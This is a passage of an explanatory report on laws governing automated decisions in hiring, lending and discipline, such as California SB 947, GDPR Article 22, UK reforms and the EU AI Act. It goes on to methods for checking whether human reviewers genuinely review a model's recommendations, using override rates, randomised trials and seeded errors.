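But somebody has to suspect a violation first. An employer that decides it relied only "partly" on a score sends no notice, much like a business that wrongly concludes its reviewers meet California's privacy rules. The law also doesn't give employees their own right to sue, according to National Law Review, although they may try another state statute that lets workers enforce the Labor Code. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier drafts of the bill let workers sue for damages.

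### What the governor refused to sign in 2025

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), in October 2025, and the veto became final in March 2026. The bill would have required employers to tell job applicants that they used an automated system in hiring decisions. But its ban on relying "solely" on such a system covered only discipline, dismissal and deactivation (the removal of a worker from an app or platform), so an employer could have let software reject every applicant as long as it told them it used software. Commentators often describe the bill as covering hiring, which is only partly true.

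Unlike the 2026 law, the bill also covered independent contractors. Employers would have had to keep a list of their systems and notify affected workers at least 30 days before introducing a new one. The bill would have barred them from using customer ratings as the only or main input for employment decisions. If an employer relied primarily on a system's output to dismiss someone, a reviewer would have had to examine that output and compile other relevant information, "if any".

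In his veto message, Newsom agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers, but he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to "even the most innocuous tools". He thought customer ratings could help employers reward good staff, and he said legislators should address specific misuses. According to Mondaq, he also wanted to see first how well the state's new AI regulations worked.

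Employers made similar objections. In *Veto Request*, a letter to the governor, state senator Choi (2025) complained that the bill covered low-risk uses and decisions in which a person was also involved. In 2026 a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that SB 947 would still raise costs, expose small firms to lawsuits over minor mistakes and discourage tools that could reduce bias. Its objections were to the June draft, and legislators later dropped the bill's coverage of contractors and its duty to investigate independently.

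Some of this criticism is fair, since a notice about every scheduling tool would probably teach workers to ignore notices. But exempting every decision with human involvement would bring back the loophole of having an employee merely click "confirm".

Under the compromise, SB 947 will require Californian employers from July 2027 to have a person corroborate a written warning that rests mainly on a score, but not the rejection of 950 applicants on the same basis. The state's privacy regulations may still give those applicants notice and a chance to opt out.

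### The largest factor, a substantial factor, a material influence

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain tools used in hiring and promotion audited for bias and to tell candidates about them, but does not forbid automated decisions. It covers a tool that "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decision-making. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this standard if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including a human's conclusions.

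The rule on weighting would settle the 40-30-30 example, because 40 is the largest weight, so the New York rule is easier to apply than "primarily relies". But it also leaves out a lot of influence. A score with 30% of the weight can decide most close contests, yet this part of the rule doesn't cover it if an interview counts for 35%.

Colorado's AI statute, as passed in 2024, set a much lower threshold. It applied to AI that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan. The definition required only that an AI system generate the factor, and that the factor assist in making the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. An employer would have struggled to argue that a score could not alter its decisions, since it presumably bought the score to influence them. The legislature later postponed the statute and revisited its terms, so the 2024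 wording may not reflect Colorado employers' current duties.

Software can avoid the EU AI Act's strictest requirements if it has little influence on decisions. Under Article 6(3), software for a listed purpose such as hiring or credit is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The software must also fit one of four descriptions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns or deviations in earlier human decisions without replacing them, or prepares material for an assessment. A program that detects duplicate applications would probably qualify.

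Recruitment software has little room to argue that it is not high-risk, because a system on the list that profiles people always counts as high-risk. A program that scores applicants on their likely performance is therefore high-risk, however little weight the employer gives the score. This rule is stricter than the SCHUFA test, which depends on how the customer uses the score. It is also more practical, because the developer has to classify the product before any customer has used it.

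### A filter at the start and a person at the end

All these tests are harder to apply when a decision has several stages. In *Is that your final decision?* (2021), an article about Article 22, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale argue that a process can have adequate human input overall and still be fully automated for some of the people in it. An early automated step can also rule out outcomes before a person gets involved, so looking only at the last step can miss the decisive one.

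For the employer that shortlists 50 of 1,000 applicants, how much the score counts depends on whether an inspector looks at the final hire or at each rejection. Suppose company policy gives the score 20% of the final mark, the interview 50% and references 30%. Those weights are correct for the 50 people who reach the interview. The other 950 were rejected without an interview mark or references, so the score alone decided their result. The score's role would look moderate to an inspector reading the policy, but the policy's weights apply to only 5% of applicants.

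Binns and Veale also ask whether a filtering step has a significant effect on everyone who passes through it or only on those it rejects. Those who pass have little reason to complain, but if the law counts only the rejected, the software has made a significant decision about one applicant and not about the next, even though it treated both the same way. A company also has to decide whether the rules apply to its system before it knows whom the system will reject. Binns and Veale doubt that courts and regulators will find clear, fair and consistent answers for many realistic processes.

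The SCHUFA ruling allows a court to treat an early score as a decision in its own right, not merely as preparation for one, so a rejected applicant can argue that the filter made the decision. But the case involved one score and one refusal, and the court's test is harder to apply when five tools from different suppliers each remove a fifth of the remaining candidates.

### One hiring process under seven tests

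Suppose an employer buys software that scores all 1,000 applicants. The recruiter reads and interviews the top 50, then gives each a combined mark based 40% on the software's score, 30% on her reading of the application and 30% on the interview. She rejects the other 950 with one click, without opening their files.

| Test | The 950 rejected unread | The 50 read and interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| UK draft criteria | Solely automated, because nobody considered their data | Probably meaningful human involvement, if she has the training and authority |
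| California privacy regulations | Covered, because nobody analysed the output | Not covered, if she meets all three requirements |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Probably a solely automated decision, because a low score always meant rejection | Depends on how often a lower score within this group led to rejection |
| SB 947 | Does not apply to hiring | Does not apply to hiring |
| Local Law 144 | Covered, because the score was the only factor | Covered, because the score has the largest weight |
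| Colorado's 2024 wording | Covered, because the score settled the outcome | Covered, because the score could alter the outcome |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | High-risk, because the software profiles applicants | High-risk, for the same reason |

The tests mostly give the same result for the 950. For the 50, the recruiter's careful review takes the employer outside California's privacy rules but makes no difference in New York, because the tool's output still outweighs every other criterion, 40 to 30. New York's duties also differ. It requires an audit and a notice, which can be useful even when a person reads every file, so the law may be less harsh on an employer with good reviewers than it seems.

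### How to fall outside a definition

The employer could escape the New York rule for the 50 by changing the weights to 30% for the score and 35% for each of the other marks. The software would still produce the same scores, and many of the same people would get jobs. The employer could also split the software's output into separate marks for skills, experience and "fit", each worth 20%, and give an interview 40%. The interview would then be the largest single criterion, although the software would supply 60% of the total. A court might add the three marks together, but the employer could argue that they are separate criteria.

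Official weights can also mislead unintentionally. In a hypothetical hiring process, an interview counts for 60% and a software score for 40%, both marked out of 100. Interviewers tend to be polite, so nearly everyone gets between 70 and 80, while the software's scores run from 50 to 90. A candidate with a software score of 90 and an interview mark of 70 gets 78 overall. A rival with a software score of 50 and an interview mark of 80 gets 68. The rival loses despite doing better on the more heavily weighted criterion, because the software's scores vary much more than the interviewers' marks. Under the New York rule on weighting, the interview still counts as the heavier criterion.

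The easiest way for an employer to adapt to SB 947 is to have a manager investigate between the score and the dismissal. The employer can then say that the score only prompted the investigation and that it dismissed the worker because of the manager's report. This is true if the manager interviewed witnesses and examined the work, and the worker has then received roughly what the law was meant to provide. But if she just copied the score's conclusion into her report, only the paperwork has changed. The burden of proof should help here, since the employer has to show that it did not primarily rely on the system, and a report that repeats the score is poor evidence of that.

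A bank worried about the SCHUFA ruling could lend to some low-scoring applicants so that a low score no longer meant refusal in "almost all" cases. Writing a policy that describes the score as one factor among many would be easier, but the policy alone should not be enough, because the ruling depended on what banks actually did with low scores.

Developers have a different option under the AI Act, which is to change how they describe the product. A tool that turns each CV into a three-line summary produces no score, so its developer might describe it as preparatory work that doesn't evaluate anyone. But if the recruiter reads only the summaries, an applicant can lose the job because the tool left out a qualification, just as they could because of a low score.

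## Exceptions, appeals and written review procedures

An employer that can neither show a real review nor claim that the score had little influence can still admit that software made the decision and look for a legal exception, which is often more honest. Under an exception, the employer does not have to pay someone to read every file, but it usually has to offer a review to anyone who asks.

### The GDPR's three exceptions

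Article 22(2) of the GDPR permits a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and also protects the person's rights, or if the person has given explicit consent.

The European regulators' guidelines, which also reject token review, define "necessary" narrowly. An automated decision is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. But the regulators accept that a company with tens of thousands of applications for one job may have no practical way to make a shortlist unless software first removes the irrelevant ones. An employer with 1,000 applications has a weaker case, because a first reading at three minutes each would take 50 hours. "Irrelevant" also suggests applications from people who lack a required qualification, not from everyone ranked 51st or lower by a suitability score.

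Employers can rarely rely on consent, because the GDPR requires people to give it freely and an applicant may fear being rejected for saying no. Consent works better for a lender that offers a choice between an instant automated answer and a slower one from a loan officer. Another exception covers decisions authorised by law, and the GDPR's recitals (the explanatory text before its articles) give the prevention of fraud and tax evasion as an example.

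Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, a company that relies on a contract or consent to justify a fully automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, so they can differ between countries. Under Article 22(4), a company may base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as health, religion or trade union membership, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases.

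### Permission with safeguards in the UK

Until February 2026 a British company needed one of the same three exceptions. It can now use almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for handling personal data, as Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* (2026) explains. These include "legitimate interests", which cover a company's own reasonable purposes unless the person's interests outweigh them. But Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires the company to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the company should explain how and why it reached their particular outcome.

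In Britain, the employer that rejected 950 applicants unread could cite its interest in efficient hiring, tell all 950 what happened and give them a way to object. If 200 object, someone with the competence and authority to change the result has to look at those 200 cases. The employer avoids reading the other 750, which gives it an incentive to write a notice that few people will act on. In France or Germany, the same employer would first have to show that one of the three exceptions applied.

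Sensitive data remains largely off limits for automated decisions. Hogan Lovells describes two exceptions: explicit consent, and a contractual or legal need combined with a substantial public interest. An employer could trigger this rule by accident, since a CV may mention a trade union post or a support group for a particular illness. If the software scores the whole text, the employer may struggle to prove that such a detail played no part in the decision.

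The UK statute also bars solely automated significant decisions that rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a short list of purposes, including crime prevention, for which an organisation may skip the usual weighing of its interests against the person's. A bank that wants software alone to freeze accounts must therefore do the weighing or find another legal ground. The new rules are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox points out, so someone software rejected in January 2026 can still invoke the old ban.

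The best argument for the British model is that a company allowed to automate openly has less reason to fake human review by employing somebody to click "confirm". The drawback is that protection now depends more on the applicant, who has to read the notice, suspect a mistake and find the time to object. Companies that operate in both the UK and the EU can apply the EU standard everywhere or run two systems. Hogan Lovells consider the first option simpler, but it gives up the freedom that the UK reform was meant to provide.

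### What the Digital Omnibus would do to Article 22

The EU may loosen its own rule, though probably by less. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital laws, on 19 November 2025, according to noyb's *Digital Omnibus Report V3* (2026). (A separate part of the same package has already postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules.) The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when companies may make them. Its proposal kept the three exceptions but added that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

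AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the Commission's proposed wording as a move away from the general ban. That description is defensible. Although the proposal would have kept all three exceptions under the same names, it would have ruled out the obvious objection to an automated refusal, that a loan officer could have handled the case.

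The member states' first draft in the Council of the EU, in February 2026, deleted the Commission's amendment and left automated decisions prohibited, according to the German news report *Datenschutz-Reform*. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the deletion. In April the Council's presidency put back a weaker amendment. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the presidency's explanatory note, says the new text preserves the prohibition, the wording as a right and the three exceptions. The text moves the Commission's idea, that a company should not have to show that only software could have taken the decision, into recital 38. The presidency's June note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), reports no further change to the article or the recital.

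A recital can guide how a court reads an article but cannot override it, so a company would still have to show that automation was necessary in some sense. A lender might argue that it sells instant loans and that human review would make them a different product. The employer with 1,000 applications would have a harder case, because even though it would no longer have to rebut the objection that a recruiter could have read them, it would still have to explain why it could not hire anyone without rejecting 950 people whose applications no one had read.

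The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026), covers the changes on personal data, research and breach notices but does not mention Article 22. If the position keeps the June wording, the Council wants only the small change in recital 38. Talks with the European Parliament will start once its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The Parliament could push for no change or for something closer to the Commission's proposal. Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

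### A refused loan and the review that follows

All these regimes depend on the difference between human involvement before a decision and human intervention after it. If software refuses a loan and an officer reads the application a week later because the applicant complained, the refusal was still solely automated, however carefully she reads it.

Human intervention also helps only those who ask for it. Suppose software refuses 10,000 loan applications, 500 of them wrongly, and 300 applicants ask for a review. If 100 of those 300 were wrongly refused, a flawless reviewer corrects 100 mistakes and never sees the other 400. Some of those 400 applicants will have assumed the computer was right, and others will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. Even a successful appeal would have come too late for anyone who needed the money that week.

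The EU has given borrowers a separate right that avoids part of this legal puzzle. Its revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages, and national rules under it apply from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, a consumer can request and obtain human intervention from the lender whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can:

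1. obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
2. express their own point of view;
3. request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

The word "involves" makes this right much broader than Article 22. A bank cannot avoid it by showing that a loan officer read the file, and an applicant need not prove that the score played a determining role. However, the directive does not forbid automated refusals, and a review may end in the same answer. Applicants also have to ask for the review, but it should help that lenders must tell those they refuse about the automated processing and their right to a human assessment.

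A useful review has to check the data behind a score as well as the calculation. Suppose an applicant says that a missed payment on her record belongs to the previous tenant at her address. The reviewer needs to see that entry, find out where it came from, and be able to order a new score without it or decide without a score. If the reviewer can only run the same data through the same software, the applicant will get the same refusal.

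The explanation matters for the same reason. Hogan Lovells report that the Dutch data-protection authority's draft guidance of April 2026 distinguishes general explanations from explanations of a particular decision. A general explanation such as "We consider your payment history" would not have helped this applicant find the mistake. "A missed payment in 2024 took your score below our limit" would have shown her where it was.

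### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Loan applicants can usually wait a day for an answer. A bank that suspects a thief is emptying a customer's account often cannot wait ten minutes, and neither can a hospital whose computers are being encrypted by malicious software. The case for letting a machine act first can be put as a comparison of expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the loss that waiting would cause, and *C* the cost of acting against someone innocent. If the action prevents the whole loss, acting first is better when

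*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a £5,000 transfer is fraudulent. Waiting to act costs £500 on average. If an analyst lifts a mistaken hold within an hour and the delay costs an innocent customer about £50, acting first costs £45 on average, so the bank should hold the transfer. But if the hold blocks the whole account for a week, the customer may miss a rent payment and incur charges, which could easily bring the cost to £800. Acting first then costs £720 on average, so the alert doesn't justify a week-long freeze.

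The example assumes that the bank counts the customer's £800 as a cost. The bank has little commercial reason to do so, especially if it has to refund victims of fraud but owes nothing for a mistaken freeze. The fraud team should therefore not decide alone whether to act first, even if its software is good.

Isolating an infected laptop is a simpler case, because the employee loses a morning's work while the alternative may be hundreds of infected machines. Few people would call this a significant decision about the employee. But the same security software may also lock a worker out of every company system because her behaviour looks suspicious. If she is paid by the shift and can't work without logging in, she loses income. Her colleagues may also suspect her of wrongdoing.

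California's SB 947, the law on automated discipline and dismissal, excludes firewalls, antivirus software, spam filters and tools for identity and access management from its definition of an automated decision system, as National Law Review reports. Without the exclusion, an employer might have had to argue over whether a blocked login was a disciplinary decision, so it makes sense for the block itself. It is less clear whether the law applies if the employer dismisses a worker because an access tool flagged her. The employer could argue that the law does not cover the tool, so nobody had to corroborate the flag. She could answer that a product that scores employees for suspicious behaviour does more than manage access. The outcome may depend on whether a court looks at the product's label or at how the employer used it.

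Urgency can excuse an action only for as long as the emergency lasts. It might explain why Uber's software suspended a driver suspected of fraud, but not why it permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. When a rating has been poor for weeks, there is time for a person to review the case. The Platform Work Directive appears to go further, since its rule that a human must decide on suspensions makes no exception for emergencies. A platform that suspects fraud at night would need a person available to decide whether to suspend the driver.

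### A workable exception procedure

Companies that require human review in their own policies also need a way to make exceptions. A company can relax its own policy but not the law, so an automatic freeze still needs a legal ground even if the board has approved it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign people to it, train them and give them a place in its structure. The paper describes at least three layers. In real-time oversight, someone can stop or change a single output before it does harm. Systemic oversight means watching results over many cases and redesigning or retraining the system. Compliance oversight enforces the law and contracts. An exception temporarily removes real-time oversight, so the organisation has to rely more on the other two layers.

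Suppose a bank wants its software to freeze accounts at night, when no fraud analyst is on duty. A procedure could run as follows:

1. The head of the fraud team requests the exception in writing. The request names the action, estimates from past cases how much the bank and its customers would lose by waiting until morning, and explains why a night shift would not solve the problem.
2. Someone outside the fraud team approves or refuses it. A compliance officer is a better choice than the team's own director, whose bonus may depend on fraud losses.
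3. The approval limits the scope. It might cover only outgoing transfers above £1,000, between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., after a login from an unknown device. Rent, wages and small card payments continue as normal.
4. Both the permission and each freeze expire. The permission ends after 90 days unless the approver renews it, and each freeze ends at 10 a.m. unless an analyst has confirmed it.
5. Before the launch, the team tests whether it can reverse a freeze within minutes and send any delayed payments. Closing an account or reporting the customer to a shared fraud database is hard to undo, so those actions stay outside the exception.
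6. The software logs the alert, the data behind it, the time, the action and the message to the customer.
7. An analyst reviews every freeze the next morning, including those that nobody has contested. Once a month the approver looks at all of them together.

The fourth step reverses the usual effect of a deadline, because the customer regains access to the account if nobody confirms the freeze. A thief may also regain access at 10 a.m. if the analysts are behind with their work. A bank that finds this risk unacceptable can hire more analysts for the morning. If freezes continued by default, customers would stay locked out of their accounts because the bank had too few analysts.

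Customers also need a way to reach a person at night, even if that person can only release money for a taxi or a hotel. An online form that promises a reply within five working days does not help someone stranded at an airport.

Exceptions tend to grow. The software might freeze 40 accounts in the first month and 900 in the sixth, because the team has gradually lowered the threshold and each renewal request copied the last. By then, most of the freezes would have nothing to do with emergencies. The procedure should therefore set limits in advance, such as 100 freezes a month or a third of freezes lifted by analysts. If either limit is exceeded, the permission is suspended until the approver has looked into the reasons.

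At that point the bank can either pay for a night shift and return to human approval, or accept that automated freezing is now its normal practice and give customers the notices, explanations and appeals that go with it. Renewing the "temporary" exception every 90 days is worse than either, because the bank then has neither real reviews nor an openly automated system.

### What to write into a review step

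Most company policies require little more than that a human review the recommendation, and a reviewer can meet that requirement in four seconds. A usable procedure specifies what she receives, what she does with it and what happens if she disagrees. This detail matters because, according to Gaube and colleagues' framework, someone can intervene effectively only if she understands when action is needed and has enough control to take it.

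A review starts with the case file. For a refused loan, the file should contain the original application, the bank statements, anything the applicant has written, and the sources and dates of outside data. It should also show which factors lowered the score. A summary by the software that produced the score is a poor substitute for the file.

The procedure can also fix the order in which she sees things. One option is to show her the file, have her note a provisional answer, and only then reveal the recommendation. The note then records what she thought before the machine could influence her, which will be useful if anyone later asks whose decision it was. This takes longer and does not suit every case. If the software has found that an identity document is forged, there is little sense in hiding that until she has spent 20 minutes on the payslips. (Whether such designs actually help reviewers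 catch mistakes is a question for experiments.)

Review time is harder to regulate, because a ten-minute minimum would be mostly wasted on simple files and might still be too short for a self-employed applicant with three sources of income. A more practical rule would limit each reviewer's daily caseload so that she has time for difficult files, and let her set a case aside without asking permission. If a deadline passes before she has finished, the case should go to a colleague, and the AI's recommendation should not take effect automatically.

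Reviewers should have to give reasons whether or not they agree with the recommendation. The procedure could ask for two or three sentences, including at least one fact from the file that the recommendation does not mention. Reviewers will probably start to paste in stock phrases after a while, and a supervisor who finds the same sentence in 60 files has reason to doubt that those cases were properly reviewed.

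Reviewers should have two escalation routes. The first goes to a senior colleague who can decide a case when the reviewer is unsure about an applicant. The second goes to someone who can have the software corrected or switched off when a reviewer sees it repeat an error, such as misreading the same kind of payslip. In Gaube and colleagues' medical example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while clinical safety officers watch for changes in the AI's performance over time. Without the second route, a reviewer can correct the errors in her own cases but not in those that go to her colleagues.

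A manager's targets may undermine the review of AI loan recommendations. If the bank pays a reviewer for each completed file, or ranks her team members by speed, reading carefully lowers her pay or ranking. Different managers should therefore be responsible for the number of loans processed and the quality of reviews. The bank also should not set a target for how often she disagrees with the AI, because a quota of 5%, for example, would lead her to overrule some correct recommendations.

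Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a bank could follow all these steps and still have poor oversight. They distinguish between taking over when the AI fails, catching its errors, and the more ambitious aim of having the human and AI together do better than either would alone. A bank that has staffed its review only for takeovers should not claim this joint improvement. Its written procedure should specify which aim the review serves, because a reviewer who catches forged documents needs different training from one expected to improve on the credit model.

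### Two people to confirm a face

EU law sets a minimum number of human reviewers for one use of AI, remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other bodily features with a database, typically at a distance and without their participation. Article 14(5) of the AI Act prohibits anyone from acting on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule takes effect on 2 December 2027, along with the Act's other requirements for such systems.

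The word "separately" matters because a second review catches more errors when it doesn't depend on the first. Suppose each reviewer alone would accept 10% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 1%. If the second reviewer saw the first one's answer and simply agreed, the figure would stay at 10%. Even when both work alone, the figure will probably be somewhere in between, because they look at the same blurred photograph and someone who resembles the suspect can fool them both.

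The Act's recitals keep the burden fairly light. The two people who confirm a match may work for different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to record their separate checks automatically in its log. A log can show that two people confirmed a match at different times from different accounts, but not whether they discussed it with each other.

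The requirement also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate there. These are some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm, and where the police may have the strongest reason to act quickly. A government could limit the harm by letting officers stop someone after one person confirms the match, but requiring a second person to confirm it before an arrest. The AI Act leaves that choice to the law that creates the exception.

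## How to measure whether the recommendation was the decision

An inspector who wants more evidence than a written procedure and a log will probably start with the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, because it is easy to calculate from ordinary records. Suppose a lender's model recommends refusing 300 of 1,000 loan applications and approving the other 700. If reviewers follow 294 of the refusals and 693 of the approvals, they agree with the model 987 times, so the agreement rate is 98.7% and the override rate is 1.3%.

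### Why agreement proves little

Both careful reviewers and rubber-stampers could produce those figures. Careful reviewers would produce them if the model was wrong in exactly 13 cases and they read every file and corrected all 13. Rubber-stampers would produce them if they clicked through without reading but changed 13 results for reasons unrelated to the files, such as a call from a branch manager. If the model was wrong in 100 cases, on average only about one of the rubber-stampers' 13 changes would correct a mistake, and the other 99 or so wrong recommendations would take effect.

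Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers change, and *f* the share of correct ones that they change. Then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The lender knows only that the left side is 0.013, and many combinations of *e*, *c* and *f* give that result. For the careful reviewers, *e* is 0.013, *c* is 1 and *f* is 0. For the rubber-stampers, *e* is 0.1, while *c* and *f* are both about 0.013. The lender could estimate *e* by having experienced underwriters reassess a random sample of files without seeing the recommendation or the reviewer's answer. Estimating *c* is harder, because the sample may contain very few errors.

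A high override rate is no better as proof. Reviewers who change 20% of a very accurate model's recommendations are mostly introducing mistakes.

The overall agreement rate can also hide which applicants benefit from review. The lender's reviewers changed 2% of the recommended refusals and 1% of the recommended approvals. If they had instead changed 13 approvals and no refusals, the agreement rate would still be 98.7%, but no applicant whose refusal the model had recommended would have got a loan. An inspector should therefore ask for the two rates separately.

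A person's decision can also match a recommendation they never saw. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly withheld a risk tool's recommendation on whether to require cash bail. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when it was provided and 69.9% when it was withheld. An auditor who saw only the 75.5% might have attributed the agreement to the tool, though most of it would have occurred anyway.

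### The capacity check

Two reviewers who each work eight hours in a day have 57,600 seconds between them, or at most an average of 57.6 seconds for each of the lender's 1,000 files. That leaves no time for lunch, meetings or slow software. An inspector can calculate this limit from the staff rota and case count before seeing any files.

Arithmetic can disprove some claims about review time. Suppose the lender says that every application gets at least three minutes of a reviewer's time. The two reviewers could have spent that long on at most 320 files, so at least 680 applicants got less.

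But a low average doesn't rule out proper reviews of some files. The reviewers could have read only the 300 recommended refusals, at just over three minutes each, and accepted the recommended approvals without reading them. A lender that did this might have a reasonable defence for the refusals, but not for the claim that a person reviews every decision.

A higher average would not prove that anyone had read the files.

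### Changing the recommendation and keeping the file

To find out how far a recommendation determines the result, someone has to change the recommendation and leave the file alone. The lender could take 400 closed applications, remove the names, and let a random draw decide whether the screen shows "refuse" or "approve". Reviewers who believe that the recommendations come from the model then decide each case as usual. Because of the draw, the 200 files marked "refuse" are about as good as the 200 marked "approve", so a large gap in refusals must come from the recommendation:

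causal influence = Pr(refusal | screen shows "refuse") − Pr(refusal | screen shows "approve").

"Pr" means probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". If reviewers refuse 35% of the files marked "refuse" and 25% of those marked "approve", the influence is 0.10. If they refuse 95% and 2%, it is 0.93. As long as no reviewer goes against a recommendation just because the screen made it, the influence is also the share of files whose result depended on the recommendation. This means 90% of applicants in the first case and 7% in the second would have got the same answer whatever the screen recommended.

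With 400 reviews, the 95% interval is roughly 0.01 to 0.19 for the first result and 0.89 to 0.97 for the second, so a modest test can easily tell them apart. (If only two people took part, the result describes those two and not the lender's other reviewers.)

The lender's ordinary records can't replace the random draw. In those records, reviewers refused 98% of applicants when the model recommended refusal and 1% when it recommended approval, a difference of 97 percentage points. But the model recommends refusing people with worse finances, so careful reviewers might have refused nearly the same people without seeing its recommendations.

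A low influence doesn't prove that the review was good, since a reviewer who ignores both the screen and the file and tosses a coin would score about zero. A good reviewer can have a moderate score, because it is reasonable to let a good model settle a close case. The lender should therefore report clear and close files separately. Suppose a panel of underwriters finds that 80% of the test files have an obvious answer. An influence of 0.02 on those files and 0.42 on the rest averages 0.10 and looks like sensible use of advice, but an influence of 0.93 on the obvious files would be very hard to defend.

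The lender should not run this experiment on live applications, because the draw would put "refuse" next to good applicants and some of them would lose a loan. In a bail hearing, the same test could keep someone in jail. Closed or invented cases avoid this harm because no decision takes effect, but reviewers may be less careful if they know that, or more careful if they suspect a test. Sending the test files through the normal queue at the normal pace should reduce both effects.

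A milder design works on live cases and gives nobody false advice. The lender can hide the model's recommendation for a random half of the applications, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did with the bail tool. If reviewers agree with the model 98.7% of the time when they see its recommendation but only 75% of the time when they don't, seeing it changes many decisions.

If agreement drops only to 97%, the result is ambiguous. The reviewers may read every file competently and nearly always reach the model's answer, or they may read carefully only when they have no recommendation to copy. The two groups would behave alike until the model made a mistake, so the lender has to check how reviewers respond to a wrong recommendation.

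### Seeded errors

Seeded cases test whether reviewers simply follow the recommendation. These are cases with a recommendation known to be wrong, mixed in with real ones. A lender could invent an applicant with a steady salary and no missed payments and have the screen recommend refusal, or invent one who plainly can't afford the loan and have it recommend approval. The software intercepts the reviewer's answer, so no real person is affected.

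Airports already do this with threat image projection (TIP). The system adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, and records whether the security officer reports it. *Covert Testing*, an archived page about US airport screening, describes a library of tens of thousands of images that can appear at any time of day or night. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

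Officers at the airport in their study had an average hit rate of 88%. But when 51 of them rated a sample of 600 images, they found about a third unrealistic. Some of the false threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how often officers would find real threats. The hit rate is still useful for comparing officers, because those who do better on TIP also do better on a separate certification test.

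The lender would have the same difficulty. A salary of exactly £30,000 next to a warning about missed payments that never happened is easier to spot than a misread payslip from a second job. The test should therefore include the kinds of mistake the model makes, in roughly the same proportions.

Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 seeded errors. The best estimate of their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%. If they caught 16 of 20, the interval would be about 58% to 92%, which is too wide to be of much use. The total can also hide a big difference between reviewers. If two reviewers saw 50 errors each, one may have caught 48 and the other 32.

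If reviewers override none of 300 recommendations, the true override rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of seeing no overrides would be only about 5%. When there are no overrides, the upper limit on the rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of reviews. This doesn't prove rubber-stamping, since the model may have been right every time. But if an independent check found that 5% of its recommendations were wrong, the 300 files would have contained about 15 errors, and the reviewers would have missed them all.

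The lender also has to choose how often to plant errors. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, which is one reason airports use TIP. If one file in ten contains a planted error, reviewers will be more alert than they would be with a model that is wrong once in 100 files, and the test will overstate how many errors they normally catch. But if only one file in 100 contains a planted error, the lender needs about 10,000 files to collect 100 planted errors, which takes ten working days at its current pace. The lender may prefer to keep the higher rate permanently so that reviewers stay alert, but then it shouldn't report the catch rate as if it applied to a queue without planted errors.

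### Measures of appropriate reliance

Many of the more detailed measures researchers have proposed start from the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes as how often people adopt the AI's advice after first disagreeing with it. The paper's measure of appropriate reliance excludes cases without initial disagreement, because they don't clearly show whether anyone relied on the system.

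The switch fraction doesn't show whether people were right to switch. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split it into two rates. The reviewer decides alone, sees the recommendation, and then decides again. The measures are:

- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the reviewer switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one ÷ all cases where the reviewer was first wrong and the AI was right;
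- relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the reviewer kept a correct answer against the AI's wrong one ÷ all cases where the reviewer was first right and the AI was wrong.

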